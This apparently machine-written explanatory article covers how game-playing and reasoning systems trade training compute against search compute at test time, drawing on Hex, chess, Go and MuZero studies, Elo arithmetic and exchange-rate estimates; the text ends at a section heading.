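# Trading training compute for search compute in game-playing and reasoning systems

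## Two ways to spend computing power on a decision

A good move in chess can come from knowledge built up beforehand or from calculation at the board. Suppose a player who has studied the game for years recognises the kind of position in front of them and moves at once. Someone who has studied far less may well choose the same move in that position after spending an hour working through possible lines of play.

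Computer programs that play games, solve puzzles or answer questions have the same two options. Most of these programs now rely on a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *Training compute* is the arithmetic that developers run once, before the system is used, to set the weights. *Test-time compute*, or inference compute, is the arithmetic that the finished system does on a particular problem or move. Training compute corresponds to the years of study, and test-time compute to the hour at the board. Within limits, a developer can reach the same strength of play by increasing either.

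*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that training compute and test-time compute substitute for each other easily. This surprised Jones, who had expected to need much less compute at test time than in training. Jones's explanation is that a search at test time only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across every position the program may meet. The benefits of training also last longer. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, a search finds strong actions from a single state but leaves nothing that carries over to other positions, whereas a network can generalise across them. An improvement in the network's weights therefore helps in every later game.

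### Measuring the exchange

Amounts of computation differ so widely between systems that researchers measure them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and 1.2 orders is a factor of about 16 (10^1.2 ≈ 15.8). Graphs of compute usually have a logarithmic axis, on which steps of equal length multiply the amount by the same factor.

For strength of play the usual measure is Elo, a rating scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for tournament players. The difference between two ratings predicts the score in a match, with a draw counting as half a win. If one player stands D points above the other, the stronger player's expected score per game is

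E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a lead of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. In a game without draws, such as Hex, where two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, E is the chance of winning, here 76 per cent. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player changes no prediction, and ratings from different pools of programs cannot be compared. The scale also assumes, as Jones points out, that strength is transitive (if A is stronger than B and B than C, then A is stronger than C). Ratings would be entirely uninformative for a game like rock-paper-scissors, which breaks this assumption. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) note in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, which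 introduced the program AlphaZero, that the many draws in high-level chess tend to compress the scale compared with Go or shogi (Japanese chess). A gain of 100 points in chess may therefore represent more improvement than the same gain in Go.

An *equal-performance curve* shows all the combinations of training and test-time compute that reach the same score. The *exchange rate* is the factor by which test-time compute can fall, at equal performance, when training compute rises tenfold. Jones measured a rate of about 15 in Hex. For example, suppose a hypothetical program with a rate of exactly 10 reaches some rating with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 10⁹ operations per move. It will reach the same rating with 10¹⁶ operations of training and 10⁸ per move, or with 10¹⁷ and 10⁷. These points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line ends where test-time compute is just enough to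 run the network once.

Programs on the curve are equally strong but differ in the total computation they use, because training happens once and calculation happens at every move. In the invented case, moving from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations of training takes an extra 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves 9 × 10⁸ on each move, so the savings equal the extra training after ten million moves. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that will serve a large public, but a program that will play only a handful of games should calculate more at each move instead.

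### How an AlphaZero-type program works

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It combines a neural network with a search. Programs of this type are the clearest example of trading training compute for search compute, because both the network and the search can be examined.

The network takes in a position and outputs a *policy* and a *value*. The policy gives a probability for each possible move, as an estimate of which moves are worth playing. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win. A program could just play the move with the highest probability, like the player who moves at once. This would take one run of the network.

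AlphaZero goes on to a *tree search*: it explicitly builds sequences of future moves, scores the positions they reach and chooses its first move accordingly. The positions are the nodes of the tree and the moves are the branches between them. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. For every move in the tree the program keeps three numbers: the probability P that the policy gave it, the count N of how often the search has gone that way, and the average value Q of the positions found beyond it. Each round of the search, or simulation, starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the largest total of

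Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where c sets the weight of the policy's opinion against the evidence so far. When the simulation arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and passes its value back along the path, updating N and Q for every move on the way.

An invented example shows how this can overturn the network's first preference. Let c be 1, let unvisited moves start with a Q of 0, and let the policy give move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.2. A starts with a total of 0.7 and B with 0.2, so the early simulations go to A. The first returns a value of 0.3, but deeper search finds good replies for the opponent, and the next three return 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. A's average value is now 0 and its bonus has shrunk to 0.7/5, or 0.14. Its total is now below B's 0.2, so the next simulation tries B. If the positions beyond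 B keep returning values around 0.4, most of the remaining simulations will go there too.

When the simulations run out (AlphaZero used 800 per move in training), the program uses the visit counts to choose a move. In a match, it plays the move it has visited most. According to Silver and colleagues, averaging also helps because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large set of positions. Conventional chess programs assume best play by both sides and carry a single position's score back to the current position, so they can carry back the largest error too.

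Training then uses the results of these searches as lessons. The program plays whole games against itself, searching at every move, and records for each position the share of visits π that each move received and the final result z. It adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the network's value and p its policy, and the sum runs over the moves. The squared term falls as the value comes closer to the actual result. The sum makes the total smaller as the policy puts its probability where the search put its visits. The search usually picks much stronger moves than the raw policy does, so the network is always learning from a better player than itself. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are stronger in turn. For chess, AlphaZero went through 44 million games in nine hours.

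In this way the search done in training ends up in the weights. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same kind of loop for Hex and compared it to a person who improves their intuition by studying worked problems and then uses it to guide further analysis. They also tested how well a network could replace a search. They trained the network on several hundred thousand decisions made by a plain tree search, which used no network and judged positions by playing random games to the end, 10,000 for each move. The network, using no lookahead, then won 87 of 162 games against that search, so the two were roughly equal.

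The network's strength depends on what it is trained to copy. Anthony and colleagues trained one version only on the move that the search finally chose and another on the full distribution of visits. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the version trained on visits was some 50 Elo points stronger, presumably because visit counts also carry information about which alternatives were nearly as good. When they used the strongest network to guide the search, the guided search beat the plain one in 97 per cent of games. It ran at half the speed, but this mattered little, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search brought a win rate of only 56 per cent.

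Training compute and test-time compute differ in when the work happens, but not necessarily in the kind of work. Much of AlphaZero's training compute was search. Its developers used 5,000 processors to generate games through search and 64 newer ones to adjust the network's weights. A strong move from a single run of the network may therefore result from a great many trials carried out before the game began.

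### Longer deliberation and inner trial

More deliberation takes different forms in different systems. A tree-search program adds nodes to its tree. A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries its internal state from one pass to the next, so it can deliberate more by making more passes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers give such an agent extra steps to compute before it moves. A language model writes more *reasoning tokens*, which are words or parts of words that it produces for itself before its final answer. Each token requires another run of the network and becomes part of the input for the next run.

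These units are convenient to count, but they don't measure how much arithmetic a program does. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then a champion among conventional programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero did not lose any of their hundred games. But it ran a deep network on each position, while Stockfish used a much simpler formula, so comparing node counts alone would greatly understate how much computing AlphaZero did.

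A system can use computing time for *inner trial*, which means forming a candidate course of action, predicting how it would turn out, and keeping, changing or dropping it because of that prediction, all before acting. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* quotes a 1943 passage in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik described the idea as using a "small-scale model" of reality to try out alternatives. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Dennett (1994) called creatures "Popperian" if they weed out bad actions in an inner environment before risking them in the world.

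The definition depends heavily on the word "because". In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) objects that Dennett sometimes sets too low a standard, admitting any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter its actions. Even classical conditioning would meet that standard, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food at the sound of a bell. Godfrey-Smith argues that trial and error has moved inside a creature only if the creature has an internal assessor of consequences. AlphaZero illustrates the difference. Its policy acts as a filter, since a move with a tiny probability hardly gets considered, and nothing in the program's design requires a forecast of what that move would lead to. The search assesses consequences, because it rejects moves based on the positions it finds beyond them.

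Having a plan is a weaker condition than inner trial. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. A chess player who has memorised the first ten moves of an opening has a plan in this sense, even if they never compared it with an alternative. The paper reserves "search" for generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Inner trial is somewhat looser than search in this sense, because it also includes a system that considers only one candidate plan, foresees a problem and revises it.

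A procedure can improve its answer by running longer without considering any possible actions or predicting their results. An old method for finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly replaces the current guess x with the average of x and 2/x. This gives 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.41422, each closer to the answer. Extra passes through a recurrent network could be improving its output in a similar way.

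A system can do better with more time without trying out options internally. AlphaZero does try out options, but we know this from its code, which its programmers wrote for that purpose, and not from its gain in strength. The code of a recurrent network or a language model doesn't guarantee that it does the same. Its developers know that the same weights ran more times, or that the model produced more text, and they can measure the improvement. That improvement would be strong evidence that the system tries out options only if systems that don't do so rarely improved with more time, and the square-root method is one that does improve.

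## Hex: training and search exchanged at a measured rate

Hex suits this measurement because researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board, without changing the rules. Players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and pieces never move or leave the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* that the first player always wins with perfect play. Training on small boards takes little compute. A conventional program called MoHex also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so researchers can measure how far a network is from perfect play.

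Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest had a single neuron (a unit that computes one number from its inputs) and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Saving copies at intervals during training gave 2,800 snapshots, each a player whose training compute was known. Every pair of snapshots for the same board size played 1,024 matches. Jones converted the results into Elo ratings and set perfect play, as represented by MoHex, at zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

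For each amount of training compute, Jones then took the best rating any network had reached. As compute increases, these ratings stay flat at the level of random play, rise steadily, and flatten out again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the training compute adds about 500 Elo, or odds of about 18 to one against the weaker player. Each row added to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by about 7⁶, or nearly 120,000. The pattern is so regular that results on larger boards can be predicted from results on small ones.

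### The exchange on the 9×9 board

In all these matches the programs searched 64 nodes per move, the same number as in training. Jones then took the trained networks for the 9×9 board and varied only the search at test time, from 1 node (playing straight from the policy) to 512. Larger searches made the same networks substantially stronger. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) refitted the results for one of these networks, which had two layers of 128 neurons. The gains were regular enough for them to predict its ratings with large searches from its ratings with small ones.

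Combining the two kinds of measurement gives equal-performance curves that are nearly straight on logarithmic axes. Their slope gives the exchange rate of about 15, which holds until the search is reduced to a single node.

Suppose a program reaches some rating with a 512-node search. With ten times the training, it needs about 34 nodes for the same rating (512/15), and with a hundred times, about 2 (34/15). The trade-off ends at about 200 times the original training, when the program needs only one node and the whole search has been replaced. This example assumes that the network stays the same size. If the extra training compute goes into a larger network, each node takes more compute to evaluate, so the number of nodes has to fall faster than the search compute.

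Conversely, at this rate, ten times the search can replace about seven times the training, or 0.85 orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range of 0.5 to 1 orders, citing Jones and a later analysis.

The two measured rates also imply a value for search in Elo. If ten times the training is worth 500 Elo, and 15 times the test-time compute is worth the same, then a doubling of search should be worth

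500 × log 2 / log 15 ≈ 130 Elo

This is a rough, derived estimate. It assumes that the slope of 500, which comes from programs with a fixed 64-node search on boards of every size, also holds along the curves for the 9×9 board. The estimate must also fail close to perfect play, where more search cannot improve play. For comparison, the chess network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gained an average of about 96 Elo per doubling between no search and 100,000 searches per move.

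### A model made of random numbers

Jones noticed that the results for training resemble a much simpler contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

The odds in this contest are easy to work out. Say one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, all from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m numbers has the same chance of being the highest, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m). Setting this equal to the Elo formula gives

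1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) = n / (n + m)

and therefore

D = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

A player who draws ten times as many numbers as the opponent has an advantage of exactly 400 Elo, and one who draws twice as many has an advantage of 120 Elo, or two wins in three. This holds whatever distribution the numbers come from. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for any system that makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one.

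A Hex program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70 per cent of games. Jones suggested that each program might in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that the program with the better strategy wins. This model predicts a win rate of 67 per cent and a slope of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with a measured slope of 500. Jones added that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

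The slope of 500 measures the effect of training compute, so the model does not describe a program trying many options and keeping the best when it chooses a move. All the programs in those matches searched 64 nodes per move, so the stronger ones did not examine more positions than their opponents. Their extra compute had gone into their weights before the game began. If the curve of a draw-and-choose contest fits programs that do no extra choosing during play, finding that curve in another system cannot show that it tries out options and chooses between them.

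The results of Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They measured four coding agents, language models that write and test programs over long sessions. Early in a session, several of the agents gained more than 400 Elo from a tenfold increase in tokens, but by the end all of them gained less than that. The gain for those agents must have passed through 400 as it fell, but nothing suggests that they were working by independent random attempts at that moment.

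### Connect Four and Pentago

The slopes differ in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-type programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They used simple networks with layers 4 to 256 neurons wide, trained each size six times from different random starting points, and had the programs search up to 300 nodes per move.

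They also put the results in a form that makes games easier to compare. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a rating R corresponds to a playing strength γ, with R = 400 × log₁₀ γ. A player's expected score is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute C, then strength grows as a power of compute, γ ∝ C^α, where α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. In the random-number model α is exactly 1, because strength is the number of draws.

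| Contest | Exponent α | Elo for ten times the training compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-number model | 1 | 400 | 67% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | about 70% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |

So the random-number model comes fairly close in Hex and fails in the other two games. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. The cause may be the games or the networks, since Jones made networks both wider and deeper, while Neumann and Gros kept the depth constant. They did check that the straight lines were not due to which programs had played each other. When they recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games involving opponents based on a perfect solver, strength grew with network size at almost the same rate.

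In an appendix, they gave fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes the same test-time compute per move. Small networks take less compute to run, so they could search up to a hundred times as many nodes as the largest ones. Among the smaller networks, strength still rose with size. Larger networks fell below this trend, and the drop began at smaller sizes when there was less compute per move, presumably because the networks could search too little.

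This experiment does not give an exchange rate, since every network had as much training as it could use. It shows that a developer must also choose whether to use test-time compute to judge each position better or to search more positions. This choice affects training as well. Neumann and Gros estimate that AlphaZero might have become stronger for the same training compute with a network up to a hundred times larger. But a network of that size would have needed far more compute at every node, which matters when a program has limited time for each move.

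### Why search can stand in for training

Jones suggests that search can replace training because it has to deal with only one position. If so, search should find a useful pattern before the network has learned it.

Lovering and colleagues tested this order of events on Jones's programs. They examined the strongest 9×9 network at 21 points during its training, looking for nine patterns that human players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect the pair. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and connects them.

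For each pattern they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the network's internal activations whether the pattern is on the board. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on boards with shuffled cells, where the patterns mean nothing in Hex. They also set up positions that the program could win only by using the pattern correctly. The program with search began to pass these tests before the network's policy did on its own, and generally before the probes got better at finding the patterns. The network then learned the patterns as it was trained to predict the search's choices.

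This fits the explanation but is not a strong test of it. Training pushes the policy to copy the search, so the policy would normally lag behind the search whatever the reason for the exchange. That order wasn't guaranteed, though, because the network could have learned a pattern first through its value estimates, as Lovering and colleagues note. They also did not alter the network's internal activations to see whether its play changed, so they showed only a correlation between what the probes detect and how the program plays.

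The explanation also does not explain the rate of 15. Suppose search needs only a millionth of the compute that training needs for the same improvement. On logarithmic axes, this constant factor moves the whole equal-performance line down without changing its slope. The explanation can therefore account for why a search uses so much less compute than a training run, but not for how much search compute a tenfold increase in training compute replaces.

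Some positions also come up far more often in training than others. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position appeared in their programs' games. The counts follow Zipf's law, best known from word frequencies, under which the frequency of the nth most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n. Much of this pattern arises because the game branches. Every game starts from the same position, many share the second, and later positions spread over more and more possibilities. Even random play in Connect Four produces a similar distribution.

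In Connect Four, the networks judged common positions most accurately and rare ones least accurately, and larger networks did better overall. A theory of language models gives a reason this could lead to a power law. A network learns the most frequent tasks first, a larger network has room for more of them, and each further task is rarer and so contributes less. This account involves no trying and choosing among strategies, though it predicts the same general kind of smooth improvement. Neumann and Gros found some support for it. When they changed how randomly the programs chose moves, the distribution of positions and the exponent for network size changed together. They say that a full theory connecting the distribution to Elo is still missing.

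The same work suggests a possible reason why training and search are so easy to exchange. In Connect Four, most of the common positions come early in the game, with an enormous number of continuations ahead, and the time a conventional solver needed to evaluate a position fell exponentially as positions became rarer. Search therefore needs the least compute on the rare positions, where the network is weakest. Hex boards also fill up move by move, and if the same pattern holds there, a modest search could make up for a good deal of missing training by handling the late positions that the network knows poorly.

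### Where the exchange stops

More training compute does not always make a program stronger. In Checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds from rows of pits, Neumann and Gros found that networks beyond a certain size played worse. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become very common in the training data. In Oware, the largest networks evaluated these endings more accurately but openings less accurately, and they lost some of their earlier accuracy on openings during training. The gain did not make up for the loss, because even an unguided search can usually find the right move in a simple ending. Training compute spent on enlarging a network past this size therefore cannot replace any search.

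Perfect play sets another limit. In Connect Four, strength rose with network size until the programs were within about 10 Elo of a perfect solver, an expected score of 49 per cent against it. After that, neither a larger network nor more search can raise the rating, so an exchange rate between them is meaningless. A 9×9 Hex board is small enough for programs to reach this ceiling too. Nobody has solved chess or Go, so it is unknown how close the best programs for those games are to perfect play. Ratings also miss mistakes that don't change the result. Lovering and colleagues found that, in a quarter of the relevant tests, the fully trained Hex program filled cells that could no longer affect the game.

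The rate of 15 also comes from a narrow range of searches. The largest had 512 nodes, fewer than the 800 simulations that AlphaZero ran for each move in training and far fewer than it ran in matches. The rate was measured for only one algorithm, which trains its network to reproduce the results of its own search. According to Neumann and Gros, their version ran the network about 2,000 times to generate games for every time it adjusted the weights. Since training already uses so much search, it is not very surprising that a better-trained network needs less search later. A system that learns without copying the procedure it uses at test time could have a quite different exchange rate.

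## Chess and Go: adding search to a fixed network

The Hex experiments varied both training and search. A simpler design freezes a trained network and changes only how much the program searches before each move. Any change in rating must then come from computation during play. In chess and Go programs, that computation is a tree search, in which the program explicitly tries out moves before choosing one, so the change in rating measures how much this helps.

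AlphaGo Zero is an early and extreme example of search strengthening a fixed network. In their 2017 *Nature* paper, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated the program at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 for its network alone. The network alone was nearly as strong as the first AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. But a gap of 2,130 points means the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. Researchers can only estimate a gap that wide through opponents of intermediate strength.

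*ELF OpenGo* (2019), a public reimplementation of AlphaZero, found that doubling the number of simulations still added about 200 Elo to its final model. Estimates in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) imply a similar average gain for KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. One KataGo network is rated 2,738 with one visit per move (no search) and about 5,124 with 4,096 visits. That is a gain of 2,386 Elo over 12 doublings, or about 199 per doubling.

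### Searching with a learned model

AlphaGo Zero uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move, so it never gets the next position wrong. DeepMind's MuZero has to learn this step. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to take an internal state and a possible action and compute the next internal state, along with a reward, a policy and a value. MuZero's tree search runs on these states, which only have to lead to accurate predictions of those three quantities and don't have to represent the board or the screen.

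In Go, MuZero searched with a learned model and matched AlphaZero, which used the real rules, at search times of up to ten seconds. Its strength kept rising over that range, although it had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. Longer search helped much less across 57 Atari video games. MuZero had trained on these with 50 simulations per move, and its average score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off or fell a little. It already played well using its policy alone, without search.

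Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate in Atari games, and that the policy had internalized the benefits of search by the end of training. A better model should make longer searches worthwhile if inaccuracy was the problem, but would change little if the policy already contained most of what a search would find.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) let trained MuZero agents search with the real game simulator to test whether errors in the learned model were limiting the gains from search. Searches of 25 to 625 simulations improved on the agents' normal performance by a median of only about 2 percentage points, so an inaccurate model was not the main obstacle in most of their tasks. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but there the simulator also revealed hidden information,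 such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

They also measured where search contributes most. Their eight tasks were two Atari games, a simplified Pacman, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three tasks of controlling a simulated body. They switched search on or off in three places: when computing the policy's training targets, when choosing actions during training, and when choosing actions at test time. The table scales scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100.

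| Search for learning targets | Search for actions in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step only | no | no | 46.7 |
| yes | no | no | 68.5 |
| one step only | yes | no | 66.7 |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search was therefore already in the weights before the test began. Search at test time helped strongly in only two tasks, 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. This result is compatible with AlphaGo Zero's huge gain from search, because a median over eight tasks hides the gain in Go. The scores don't give an exchange rate between training compute and search compute, because searching throughout training takes far more compute than searching in a test.

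Hamrick and colleagues also found a case where search could not replace training. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of the simplified Pacman game and tested them on a different kind of maze. With the learned model, search raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new kind of maze. The search still relied on a policy and value function that did not fit these mazes.

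### Doubling the search in chess

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) tested a frozen network against the same opponent at five search budgets. The network scored 0.318 with 200 visits per move, 0.537 with 400, 0.580 with 600, 0.662 with 1,000 and 0.748 with 1,600.

By the Elo formula, these scores put the network 133 points below its opponent at 200 visits, 26 above at 400 and 189 above at 1,600. The first doubling added about 158 Elo and the next two about 82 each. According to the study, single steps are noisy, and its own fit over the better-measured part of the range gives about 81 Elo per doubling. Extra visits were still changing decisions at 600 visits, where the program's choice differed from that of its own 10,000-visit search in more than a quarter of positions.

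Matches with the final network covered a wider range of search counts. Going from 100 searches per move to 1,000 added 469 Elo, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the last, to 100,000, added 137. The gains per doubling were 141, 57 and 41 Elo. At the two largest search counts, the program also examined several positions in parallel, which weakens a search because it picks some positions before it has the results for others. But by the study's estimate, the loss is roughly 6 Elo for each doubling of the number examined at once, too little to explain the shrinking gains.

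*Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), which its author posted to a computer-chess forum in July, reports a smaller and steadier gain. The network had 3.45 million weights and learned from positions evaluated by Stockfish. Its Elo rating was 2,448 without search, 2,734 with 800 simulations and 2,967 with 12,800. After the first 800 simulations, each doubling added about 55 points, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the number of weights changed the rating at 800 simulations by only 32 points, well within the margin of error of about 80. The larger network may have needed more training, since both went through the data only once.

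Training on about eight times as much data raised the network's rating by roughly 90 Elo. Since the network saw each position once, this also took about eight times the training compute. At the same rate, ten times the training compute would add about 100 Elo, the same gain as 3.5 times the search. In Hex, Jones found that ten times the training compute was worth far more, about 15 times the search. However, the 90 Elo gain is no larger than its margin of error, so the comparison is weak evidence.

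### How a coarse rating produced a false saving

Alsakka's paper also shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Alsakka tried a staged search, which first gave every move a few simulations and then concentrated on fewer and fewer moves. With ten stages, it took 275 milliseconds per move, 4.8 times as fast as the ordinary search, which took 1,330. The two versions had ratings of 2,570 and 2,683, each with a margin of error of 89 points, and Alsakka at first considered them equally strong.

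Thousands of direct games between the two versions overturned this. With the same number of simulations, the staged search was about 200 Elo weaker. With the same time per move, it was an estimated 17 Elo weaker, with an uncertainty range from 66 weaker to 31 stronger. Alsakka withdrew the claim and concluded that there was no net saving.

If the errors in two ratings are independent, the margin of error for their difference is 89 × √2, or about 126 Elo. At 55 Elo per doubling of search, that is worth 2.3 doublings, or nearly five times the search. These ratings are therefore too imprecise to distinguish a real 4.8-fold saving from no saving.

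Any exchange rate has the same weakness, because it compares the compute of systems that are supposed to be equally strong. Ratings rise with the logarithm of search, so a modest error in rating becomes a large error in compute. Jones's 1,024 games per pair in Hex give a much safer margin of error, about 21 Elo for two evenly matched programs.

### A language model in a search, and a search in a language model

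A program can also build its search around a language model. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, 2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights only on text describing games. Given a position, the model lists possible moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then gives its choice. It can also write out the position that a move leads to, so a search can use the model in place of the rules.

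In "external" search, an ordinary program builds the tree and calls the model for each new position. The model's chess rating was 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations, 3,157 with 1,000 and 3,209 with 2,000. The total gain was 286 Elo, and each doubling between 100 and 2,000 simulations added about 51. The absolute ratings are rough because they depend on Stockfish's ratings in fast games, and the model with search is too slow to play at that speed. In Connect Four, 1,000 simulations added 401 Elo, and in Hex, 500 added 335. Part of the gains in Connect Four and Hex may come from a better way of choosing a move from the model's estimates, which alone added 48 Elo in chess.

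The gain from search also depends on what counts as playing without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) separates two versions of AlphaZero without search. One runs the network once and plays the move with the highest policy probability, while the other evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. The language model also compared several moves before any tree search began, so its starting rating already included some of the benefit of considering alternatives.

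For "internal" search, Schultz and colleagues trained the same model further on search trees written out as text, with values from Stockfish. The model then writes a whole tree in one call. It lists promising moves and the positions they lead to, evaluates the replies, and carries the values back to the first move, assuming both sides play their best. The prompt sets how many moves to consider in each position and how many moves ahead to look. The largest setting tested was four moves wide and two deep, or at most 4 + 16 = 20 positions beyond the current one.

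The model played better as its trees, and therefore its responses, became longer. It wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 per cent of 5,980 test positions. In one example, it first gave its highest ranking to a move that did not win, but it chose the only winning move after following three moves one step further. These results are not directly comparable with those from external search, because the researchers stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage.

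The program's code guarantees that the choice depends on the predicted outcomes when search is external. When search is internal, a reader can see candidate moves, predictions and a change of choice in the text, and can learn much more from these than from a rise in rating. But the text alone does not prove that the final move depends on the values written before it. A researcher could test this by changing one of those values and checking whether the choice changes.

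### Why returns differ between games

| Game | Source of the figures | Range of search per move | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* | 1 to 4,096 visits | about 200 |
| Chess | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 400 to 1,600 visits | about 81 |
| Chess | Alsakka | 800 to 12,800 simulations | about 55 |
| Chess | Schultz and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 simulations | about 51 |

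Some of the variation comes from the ranges of simulations tested, since the first simulations usually add the most strength. The networks also differ, and a good evaluation can replace a large amount of search. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a vision transformer needed 65,536 visits per move to reach a rating of 3,974, while a KataGo network reached 3,951 with 64 visits, about a thousandth as many.

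The self-play chess study found something similar when it trained a network with about a thirteenth of the weights to imitate its main one. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network was rated 2,873, about the same as the main network with 1,000. Even if each of its searches took only a thirteenth of the arithmetic, the small network needed more than seven times as much computation per move. Giving both networks more search can also widen the gap. An earlier imitation network trailed its original by 176 Elo when both used 25 searches and by 258 when both used 250.

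Averaging in a tree search helps much less when the network makes the same mistake throughout the tree. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit such a weakness in KataGo. It lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, 95.7 per cent against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 72 per cent against KataGo with ten million visits, although it loses to human amateurs. In the first two matches, KataGo had an added rule to stop it passing too early. More search rarely corrected KataGo's wrong predictions of how its moves would turn out.

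Search can hurt performance when it explores moves the network seldom plays. When Hamrick and colleagues made MuZero examine all moves evenly instead of following its policy, performance collapsed, even when it searched with the real simulator. They suspect that the value estimates were poor for moves that were rare in training.

Games also differ in how far ahead their traps lie. In chess, a capture can look good until the opponent recaptures. Alsakka tested searches of fixed depth and found that looking one move ahead changed the rating by −34 Elo, two moves by +103, four by +238 and six by +447. Alsakka attributes the initial loss to unseen recaptures. That loss is within the margin of error, but the rise with depth is too large to be noise. Search helps most when a trap is too deep for the network to detect at once but shallow enough for the search to reach. Deeper search helps less when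 a mistake shows immediately or chance decides what follows.

Search depth may matter less during training. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero still learned a reasonably strong policy for Sokoban and 9×9 Go when its training searches looked only two steps ahead. Their Go agent was far weaker than KataGo, though. It won 72 per cent of games against a program that plays at the level of a strong amateur.

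Finally, search can add less as play approaches perfection. KataGo still gains about 200 Elo per doubling well above the best human ratings, which suggests that even very strong Go programs are far from perfect play. The distance is harder to judge in chess because draws compress the Elo scale. In the self-play study's most evenly scored matches, 24 of 100 games were draws when the network played without search, and 56 of 100 were draws when it used 100,000 searches.

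## Chess networks that choose a move in one pass

A chess network can also play without search. Nearly all its computing then goes into training, and during play it does the same amount of arithmetic for every position, however difficult, so extra time cannot make it stronger. If the network still looks ahead internally, this would not show up as a gain from longer computing, and researchers could find it only by examining the network's activations.

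### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

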